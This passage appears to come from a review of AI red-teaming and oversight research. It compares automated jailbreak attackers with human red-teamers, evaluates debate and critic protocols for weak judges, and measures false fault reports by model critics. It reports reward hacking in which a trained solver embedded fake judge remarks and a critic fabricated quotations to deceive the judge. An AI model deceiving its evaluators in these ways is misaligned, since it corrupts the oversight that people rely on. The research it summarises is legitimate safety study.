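The strict rule makes sense because an attack is a poor test of the protected model's safeguards if an unprotected model does the difficult part. But a criminal doesn't have to follow the rule. If the protected model supplies the one step that no freely available model can manage, its safeguards have failed in the way that matters most to a victim, yet the attack wouldn't count as a break under the rule. Anthropic could tell these cases apart by giving the same tasks to the unprotected model alone. The comparison is also fair only if the experts knew the rule from the start, since people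 who believe they may use other tools will use them.

Persistence probably explains part of Anvil's lead. On the hardest set of cybersecurity tasks, it sent the target an average of about 2,800 messages per task. A person sending one message a minute would need about 47 hours to match that. In one of Anthropic's tests, though, two outside teams put in more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

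### Which attacks each side found

Success rates don't show whether people and models find the same weaknesses, so Anthropic sampled the attacks from the biology test and had Claude sort them into 54 kinds of strategy.

| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score on 21 |
| Only people | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
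| Only Anvil | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

People used 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil used 36. A company that replaced its bounty hunters with Anvil would have missed 18 strategies, a third of the total. By this measure, people attacked in more varied ways, even though they lost nearly every pairing.

The 18 human strategies may have scored lower partly because of how people carried them out, since a score depends on execution as well as on how good the strategy is. Anvil did better than people on 21 of the 30 strategies they shared, so some of the 18 might work much better if Anvil used them. Anthropic could test this by giving Anvil the 18 as starting strategies. Because Anvil can be given strategies this way, some of the 30 may also have come from people, which complicates that count.

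The numbers are uncertain. A strategy that is missing from a sample may still occur in the full records. The overlap also depends on how finely Claude sorted the attacks, and would differ between 20 broad kinds and 200 narrow ones. The median for Anvil's own strategies is based on only six. Because Claude was used for both the attacks and the sorting, it may have found it easier to tell apart people's ideas than variations on its own ideas.

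People had evidently already thought of the basic idea behind a class of attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found and that OpenAI calls novel. Dziemian and colleagues list a strategy with the same name among the 27 they identified in Gray Swan's contest for human red-teamers, where it had the highest success rate. The attacks may differ in detail, since OpenAI's class consists of direct injections and the contest dealt with indirect ones.

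### Evidence from outside the companies

The strongest outside support comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which reports that its fully automated attack got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Those classifiers had withstood more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming with only one fully successful attack. The institute doesn't sell the models it tests, but it did invent the attack, and the human hours came from earlier work, so the comparison wasn't on equal terms. The result also concerns automation in general and provides little evidence about whether an attacker needs adversarial training.

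Outsiders can't easily repeat the two main comparisons. Gray Swan has published the software for its contest, so anyone can test an attacker on the same scenarios, but outsiders can't use GPT-Red or a Claude model without its safeguards as the attacker.

Real traffic provides another check on whether an automated attacker predicts what people will do. As Anthropic improved the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning, Anvil needed about three times as many requests to break them. According to 智东西, the success rate of extraction in real traffic fell over the same period from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5, and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic had introduced other protections at the same time and doesn't attribute the whole decline to Anvil. Still, the defences that were harder for Anvil to break were also harder for real users to break.

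### What the tests leave out

In all of these tests, people decided beforehand what would count as a failure. Someone at Anthropic chose the eight biology questions, and someone at Gray Swan wrote down the harmful action for each scenario. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts automated methods by how they learn which harm to look for. Some let the developer specify the harm directly, some learn it from examples or a classifier's feedback, and some do both. In each case, the attacker starts from a human judgement about what is harmful, either in an instruction or in the data.

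Human red teams have often worked without such a list. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published nearly 39,000 attacks in which crowdworkers tried to make language models behave badly. The harmful replies ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice, much of which a classifier of offensive words would have missed. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 overview that some of its human campaigns explore areas where it has no clear policy. The company decides afterwards whether a reply broke an existing rule or whether a new rule is needed.

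Some failures are visible only to people who know the subject. An American engineer can miss what is inflammatory in a reply about another country's election, while someone who lives there would notice it. OpenAI recruits outsiders for their knowledge of natural science, cybersecurity, regional politics or a particular language. Anthropic reported in 2023 that it had spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts on biological risks, and that an important aim was to turn their knowledge into automated tests.

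That aim helps explain why people do so badly in the comparisons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that Anthropic has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative evaluation. If people explore first and developers then turn their discoveries into tests, a model can compete only on the part of the work that people have already finished, and people get no credit for the discoveries. The paper also notes that critics such as Friedler and colleagues doubt that red teaming of any kind can properly assess the harm AI does in society.

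Model red teams can also find new attacks. OpenAI shipped a security update for the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated red-teaming uncovered a new class of prompt injections. But the attacker was already searching for prompt injections. Finding a new route to a known harm is different from recognising a harm that nobody had listed, and no published comparison measures the second.

Human teams don't always live up to this description either. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 15 people who red-team generative AI, reports that they rarely considered users' perspectives and that the work often took place just before a product's release, too late to affect its design. A red team of engineers who have never met a user may not be much better than a model at anticipating what will harm users.

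The scores also don't measure accountability. A human tester can explain why they stopped looking, sign a report, and lose work or reputation if it turns out to be careless. None of this applies to GPT-Red, so responsibility for its results falls on whoever ran it and chose what to publish. Independence matters for the same reason. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic let UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test several versions of its classifiers. An outside institute could do such work with its own attacker model, so its separate responsibility for the findings matters more than its use of human testers.

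### People and models together

AI companies still pay people to attack their models. Gray Swan's arena offers prize money and adds the attacks it collects to public benchmarks and leaderboards, as *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt-injection contest between late 2025 and August 2026, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the partners. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, is now sponsoring a three-week contest with other leading developers. The contest offers large prizes and lets people attack agents in the form customers use. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party red teams alongside GPT-Red.

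Some of this may be habit or public relations, but the 18 strategies that only people used are a good practical reason for it. A contest also attracts skilled attackers whom a company can't easily identify in advance, and Dziemian and colleagues found that a few such contestants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

Red-teamers have been slow to rely on automated tools. Of the 15 people interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for such tools but did not depend on the ones they had. The interviews predate GPT-Red and Anvil, and opinions may well have changed since.

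A small experiment suggests how people and models could share red-teaming work. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) describes a tool that rewrites a person's test messages as if various other people had written them. The eleven participants who used it found the rewritten messages helpful even when they were not entirely realistic. Those who edited the tool's versions more tended to succeed more often (correlation 0.79), while those who spent their effort inventing more personas tended to succeed less often (−0.68). With so few participants, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94, and better red-teamers may simply edit more. If the pattern holds, people may do better to let the tool produce the variety and spend their own time improving its most promising drafts.

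## Does a model's criticism help whoever must judge?

Finding a real fault achieves nothing if the judge doesn't believe the critic, and a critic can also mislead the judge by inventing faults. In OpenAI's early experiments, people found more flaws with a model's help, but they were reviewing short summaries and pieces of code that they could largely check themselves. It is harder to know how much criticism helps a judge who understands less than the models do. Most research on this question is about debate, in which two models argue in front of a judge.

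### Debate as first proposed

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei described a game in which two models answer the same question and then take turns making statements. A person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the models train by self-play to win. The proposal rests on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the Nash equilibrium is for both models to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The three researchers left it to experiments to show where the premise holds. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

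In principle, debate lets a judge rule on work that is far too long to read. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The model that wrote the change traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that a different version is installed. The judge only has to look up a version number. If every exchange halves the part in dispute, 20 exchanges reduce an argument of a million steps to one.

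### What the judge could see

Early experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Very short debates between people didn't help the judges, but longer ones did in a New York University study that became *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) reports that the judges eventually reached about 84% accuracy, about 10 points better than with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. But after months of practice, the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions.

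Two studies from 2024 replaced the human debaters with language models. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the judge could not see the story. Kenton and others at Google DeepMind also tried tasks where the judge could see everything, and found small gains or none there. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarizes the finding that without hidden information, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak judge directly.

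Debate may have helped with the stories mainly because the debaters quoted them. As Bowman points out, a long enough debate would quote the whole story, and the judge could then ignore the arguments and read it. Someone who checks a proof or a program usually has all of it already, so the disappointing results are more relevant to critics.

Consultancy can also be too easy to beat. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the AI judge in an earlier study believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer in half of the cases, such a judge is right about 90% of the time when the adviser argues for the right answer and 10% when it argues for the wrong one, so its overall accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

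### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) avoids both problems. The judge sees the whole task, and no model has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. The same model in the role of critic says whether it agrees and why, and the two discuss the solution. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. All the models were general models that were given instructions but no special training for their roles.

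The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge who approves everything. If 80% of the solutions are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 44%.

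| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (may be chance) | 82% | 31% |
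| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (may be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns cover only correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider more reliable. Three pairings therefore show gains of about 7 to 16 points, and the other two show no clear gain.

A missed fault here means that the judge endorses a wrong answer, which Elasky and colleagues call a false positive, and a false alarm means that the judge rejects a right one. In the three successful pairings, debate helped mainly by reducing missed faults. With Gemini, for example, the judge missed a fault in 18.3% of all puzzles under consultancy and in 8.3% under debate. False alarms stayed below 4% in all three pairings. Reducing missed faults is more valuable if the verdicts serve as rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer trains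 the proposer to produce more like it.

Nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism. When the three judges in the successful pairings saw only the critic's opening statement, they gave the same verdict as they did with the discussion 94% to 99% of the time. Leaving out the discussion cut the estimated cost with Gemini from 49 cents per puzzle to 13. On the programming problems, adding a second proposer that defended its own solution did not have the same effect as adding a critic, so the judge wasn't benefiting simply from having more to read.

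### When criticism gets through

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of summarising it. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because that was true in all five pairings, including those where debate didn't help.

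In one programming problem, the program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program only ruled out totals below n. With three nodes, it would accept totals of 3 and 4, although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge went through the sample inputs and one trivial case, and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge worked it out again, made up its own test and rejected the program.

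The gpt-oss-20B judge had a similar opportunity to use a correct criticism but did not. The critic pointed out that a program gave the wrong output for an input of 0. The judge replied with a table that incorrectly stated that the program handled 0 as a special case, and it approved the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one of them would be enough, and it covered only five pairings. A further test supports the first condition, though. Elasky and colleagues gave the Qwen transcripts to a stronger judge, the same model as the critic. The score with debate hardly changed, from 83.3 to 83.7, but the score with consultancy rose from 69.2 to 80.5. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, so a critic helps a judge less if the judge can already find most of the faults.

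In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's opening scored within 3 points of the critic. A developer could have dropped the judge and used the critic's verdict with much the same result. A judge is still worth keeping because the critic may be mistaken or dishonest, but the experiment did little to test a dishonest critic. The instructions for the programming tasks described the exchange as a collaborative review, in which a critic would lose by objecting to a correct solution.

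A faulty answer key can also make a debate look worse than it was. In an earlier experiment on 1,140 programming tasks, the judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to flaws in the tasks, 57% of which had at least one. In one task, the description implied a list of ten items, but the test required nine. Both debaters followed the description and produced ten, the judge agreed with them, and this was scored as an error.

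### Checking an answer on its own terms

Many of the remaining missed faults shared a cause, which Elasky and colleagues call frame inheritance. A judge or critic accepts the proposer's rule, or its way of dividing up the problem, and then checks the answer against that framing instead of against the task.

In one puzzle, the proposer said that the answer consisted of four quarters: a copy of the input, two mirror images and another copy. The judge compared rows of the answer with this pattern, found that they matched and approved the answer without checking whether the pattern was right. One of the puzzle's worked examples didn't follow the pattern, and the answer was wrong in 165 cells.

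When a critic was present, the judge rejected an answer to the same puzzle. The critic had raised an objection and then dropped it, but the judge tested the objection on all five worked examples. A critic's objection can therefore lead a judge to re-examine the task even if the critic abandons it.

Frame inheritance occurred in 89% to 100% of the faults that judges missed on the logic puzzles. It also occurred in at least 85% of the faults that critics missed, so adding a critic does not reliably protect against it. On the programming problems, the weaker judges more often repeated the proposer's claims as if they had verified them. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts and no person checked a sample of its labels, so these percentages are only rough evidence of which mistakes were common.

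Elasky and colleagues suggest rewarding critics for offering tests that could prove their criticism wrong, such as a specific input on which they predict a program will fail. They also suggest that judges compare the proposer's view of the problem with the critic's before ruling. Neither would help if the critic and the judge misread the task in the same way.

### A flaw nobody can locate

An honest critic may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. The original version of debate allowed the judge to treat a failure to refute an argument as proof that it was right. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

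Brown-Cohen and colleagues use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is really the product of two large primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Bob has to guess which range to challenge, and Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones. If only one range in ten contains a factor each time, Bob has one chance in 1,000 of guessing right three times in a row. A judge who sees him fail will probably side with Alice.

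Judges in the New York study gave probabilities, so a judge who found a debate confusing could stay close to 50%. This prevents a confident mistake, but it also lets a dishonest debater avoid defeat by being confusing.

### Putting a probability on every claim

Bob has an easier job in prover-estimator debate. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further. They continue until the claims are simple enough for a person to judge. Alice wins points in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses points if she was wrong.

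Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob doesn't have to accept her conclusion either, because he estimates the claims jointly and can say that one of the ten must be false. To gain points on average, Alice would have to know something about where the flaw is, and in an obfuscated argument neither side knows that.

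Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from winning with about as much computation as she uses. For an honest Alice to win, two assumptions must hold. She must be able to answer all the smaller questions that her argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, and a stable argument has a small ρ. If two thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. An argument that needs ten claims to be true at once has a ρ of 10, so a 1% doubt about each claim can become a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

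If a correct argument is unstable and Alice can't find a stable one, she loses. The protocol thus accepts some false alarms in order to avoid missed faults, which is sensible when a mistake would be dangerous but could rule out long chains of reasoning. (Three of the researchers later corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.)

The guarantees may also be too weak to use in training. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the argument. If ρ is 4 and d is 5, that is 1/4,096, although the reward for a single round can be as high as 1. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The result also assumes that people judge the final claims correctly and that training reaches the equilibrium.

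### Critics that learn to persuade

Debate rewards models for persuading the judge, which is useful only if it is easier to persuade the judge of the truth than of a falsehood. Some evidence suggests that it is. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training models to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. In both studies, each side had an answer to defend and could quote evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

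In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a critic whose only job was to argue that a solution was wrong. They trained one Gemini model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

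Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

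However, the critic also learned to deceive. In early experiments it won almost every case by writing at great length. Length limits of up to 150 words solved this problem but left little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capital letters, which easily swayed the judge. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, since it earned its reward only when the judge rejected them.

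Letting the solver rebut the critic helped the weakened judge, but rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. A likely explanation is that their critics had not learned to bluff, so rebuttals had little to correct.

It is less clear whether the critic has to be trained. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training on 28 questions by generating many solutions and favouring those the judge liked best. Adding a prompted critic reduced the harm from solutions that fooled the judge, and favouring the most effective criticisms brought no measurable further gain. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that critics that didn't learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic. A prompted critic may be enough until the solver learns to get past it.

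A critic trained to be right may still fail to convince anyone. In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to reward a critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar claims about science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a lone adviser didn't help. The improvement is real, but guessing at random between two statements would score 50%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop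 may be due to chance.

When several copies of the same AI judge discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. The opposite happened in groups of different models. For human judges, weighting votes by confidence worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models cooperate instead of competing, and reduce their disagreement to a simple point the judge can check. It reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average. A model trying to mislead the judge has little reason to help find that point, so the method may work best with critics that are already fairly honest.

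## How often do model critics report faults that are not there?

Estimates vary widely. Outside firms reviewed security flaws reported by Anthropic's Claude models and confirmed 94% of them, according to Anthropic (2026). In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) studied automatic evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, and found that only 0.6% of the faults they reported on a test set were real. Some of the gap comes from differences between the critics, but much of it comes from the material they review and from what people agree to call a fault.

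### Why critics invent faults

A model that has learned to be helpful tends to report faults when asked to find them, because the request implies that some exist. It can also write a convincing bug report when there is no bug. In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) describes the core problem as training that optimises language models for plausibility rather than correctness.

Training rewards can make false alarms more common. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for reporting a real fault and loses c points for a false alarm. If a suspected fault has probability p of being real, reporting it earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c at 1, the critic maximizes its reward by reporting only faults that are more likely real than not. With c at 0.1, it does so by reporting anything with more than a 9% chance of being real, and with no penalty,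 by reporting every suspicion. OpenAI's code critic still invented bugs even though raters marked down invented bugs during its training.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

Even a fairly accurate critic produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If 50 of the 1,000 steps in an argument or program are faulty, a critic that catches 90% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will report 45 real faults and 95 false ones. Its precision is therefore 45/140, or 32%. The table shows results for the same critic on work of varying quality.

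| Faulty steps in 1,000 | Real faults reported | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

To reach 50% precision, this critic would have to flag at most 4.7% of the sound steps if 50 steps were faulty, and at most 0.09% if only one were faulty.

A critic's reports therefore become less reliable as the faults it finds are corrected. If the author fixes all 45 real faults the critic found, five faulty steps remain. On a second pass at the same rates, the critic would report 4.5 real faults and 99.5 false ones, a precision of about 4%. Its precision would probably be even lower, because it has already missed those five once.

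A false alarm also becomes more likely as a proof gets longer. If a critic has an independent 10% chance of objecting to each sound step, a flawless 20-step proof has only a 12% chance of drawing no objections.

### Rejecting correct programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms by giving models programs known to be correct. For each of more than 700 short programming tasks, they paired a correct solution with a buggy one and asked five models, which could not run the code, whether each program met its written requirement. In the simplest version of the test, the models answered only yes or no. In another, they also explained their answer. In the most demanding, a model that answered no had to explain why and then fix the program.

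The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of three sets of tasks.

| Model | Yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

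Asking for an explanation alone helped two of the models a little and hurt the other three. Asking for a fix as well gave every model more false alarms than asking only for a verdict, and the same was true on the other two sets. On MBPP, the largest set, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. This is surprising because people often ask a model to explain itself in the hope of a more careful answer. The wording may partly explain the result, since the most demanding version asked for extra work only after a "no", which may have suggested that "no" was the expected answer.

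The stricter reviews missed fewer faults. GPT-4o approved 19 buggy MBPP programs when it gave only a verdict and almost none when it had to propose fixes. But it also rejected 451 correct programs, up from 184, which is about 14 more false alarms for each additional buggy program it caught.

Half of the programs in this test were buggy, far more than in most finished software. If only 5% had been buggy, then at GPT-4o's HumanEval rates, about 16% of the programs it flagged would have been buggy when it gave plain verdicts, and about 7% when it wrote reviews with fixes.

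Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs and found that 48% alleged a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task never stated. Few were quibbles about style. A programmer has to work through an alleged logic error before dismissing it, which takes more effort than skipping a complaint about variable names.

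A critic can also correctly reject a program but misidentify its bug. When GPT-4o rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation identified the right type of bug only 59% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o itself. A programmer who trusted the other explanations might have fixed the wrong thing.

All five models are now old, and the tasks are much shorter than real software. Some of the programs labeled correct may also follow only one of several reasonable readings of the task, in which case rejecting them is not entirely wrong. Current models may well report false faults less often, but a longer review is not necessarily more accurate.

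### A flood of flags at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, whose products include chatbots and lesson-planning tools, has 21 evaluators. Each is a general model with a written rubric for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Over six months, the evaluators ran 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined the reported failures and failed to corroborate 94% of them.

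The second model may have been wrong in some of those cases, so 94% isn't an exact false-alarm figure. The test set gives better evidence, since fixed rules and human reviewers found only 24 real failures among its 4,002 flags. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that once a product works well, false alarms will far outnumber real failures even if only 1% of its output is wrongly flagged.

Some rubrics almost guaranteed false alarms. The sycophancy rubric counted three phrases of praise close together as a failure, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections. The team rewrote most of the rubrics to require clearer or more pervasive failures and chose the best model for each evaluator. Many evaluators now also run several times, up to five, and flag a failure only if every run finds one.

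Requiring several runs of a critic to agree can sharply reduce false alarms, but it also misses more real faults. If three runs each wrongly flagged 10% of sound steps and caught 90% of faults, independently of one another, all three would flag the same step for 0.1% of sound steps and 73% of faulty ones. Runs of the same model tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice.

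After the changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags on the test set, of which 43 were real, a precision of 48.9%. They also caught every case in a separate set of 570 deliberately severe failures. These results may be too favourable, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same artificial test set and checked the flags differently before and after the changes. The team also made all the changes together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

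When the runs disagree, the case goes into a lower-priority record. That is reasonable for analysts deciding how to improve a product, but it would be dangerous in a filter that has to stop a harmful message before a pupil sees it.

### Who checks the reports?

Models can produce reports much faster than people can check them. The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. Agarwal recounts that AI-generated reports drove the share of submissions that the maintainers could confirm below 5%. The project closed this bug bounty program on 1 February 2026.

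Invented reports then largely stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that maintainers were again confirming 15% to 16% of reports, a rate at least as high as before AI, although reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Ending the payments removed a reason to submit careless reports, but the models were also improving, so it is hard to say which caused the decline.

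Exaggerated faults have since become a bigger problem than invented ones. In May, curl received a report from Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed. Stenberg writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the security team accepted one after hours of checking. Of the other four, three were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, very few of which were false alarms.

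In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*: five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong. The suggested patch for that last one would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. The scanner's precision was therefore 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for bugs of any kind. (The first figure is partly the result of curl's decision to raise its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.)

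Accurate reports also take time to handle. Stenberg complains in *ignore the slop* that they now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. Someone has to verify each claim, judge how serious it is and write a patch, and earlier in the year this took up almost all of Stenberg's working days.

Anthropic's public records show a similar backlog across hundreds of projects. By 2 November, its models had found 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and, to Anthropic's knowledge, had patched 629 of the flaws. Security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, 15 more than in September. The ledger withholds many details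 until a disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

A flaw that remains unpatched may still be real, since its maintainer may not have got to it yet. The 94% that the firms confirmed were not all useful reports, because the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The figure is consistent with curl's experience, because the firms were judging whether a flaw was real, and 41 of the scanner's 45 findings in curl were real bugs. The firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to the serious ones, so the rate may differ for the rest.

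Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human checking as the bottleneck. The company has sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, and it warns that these may contain false alarms. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings, but they still have to filter out any false alarms as well as write the patches.

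### Agents that try to disprove each finding

Agarwal tried to have models, rather than people, do the first round of checking. Over 31 days, Agarwal used AI agents to look for defects in seven targets, including encryption libraries and the official standard for the C++ programming language.

Several agents first search different parts of a program for flaws. For each candidate, one agent then argues that the flaw is real while two others try to disprove it. The opponents see only the claim, so the advocate's reasoning can't influence them. If neither can refute it from the code, and the advocate has a plausible case, the candidate goes to a second round with two advocates and three opponents. Survivors must then pass an actual test, and finally a model from a different family reviews them.

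The process eliminated about 135 of about 171 candidates, or 79%. Agarwal estimates that the first round removed 63% of the candidates and the second round removed 42% of those left. Those two rounds account for nearly all of the 135, but Agarwal also says the final review removed about five, so the breakdown is approximate. In the two campaigns that used the method in its settled form, it eliminated 25 of 30 candidates (83%).

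Nobody checked all the rejected candidates, so some of the 79% may have been real flaws. The evidence is stronger for the candidates that survived, because outsiders accepted many of them. Four received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known security flaws, and the C++ committee accepted a correction to the standard.

An early campaign, before Agarwal made tests compulsory, went badly wrong. The agents claimed that part of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, leaked information when it decrypted altered messages. If an attacker can tell whether an altered message decrypts to something in the right format, they may be able to work out the original after many attempts. Ten agents assigned to review the claim unanimously endorsed it. (Agarwal sometimes gives the number as more than 80, the size of the whole campaign.)

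Another agent, starting afresh, then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two with a wrong key produced identical results, so an attacker could not have told them apart. The reviewers had all assumed that a correctly formatted result meant OpenSSL had recovered the real key. When the message has been altered, OpenSSL recovers a wrong key, and the next check fails just as it does when the format is wrong.

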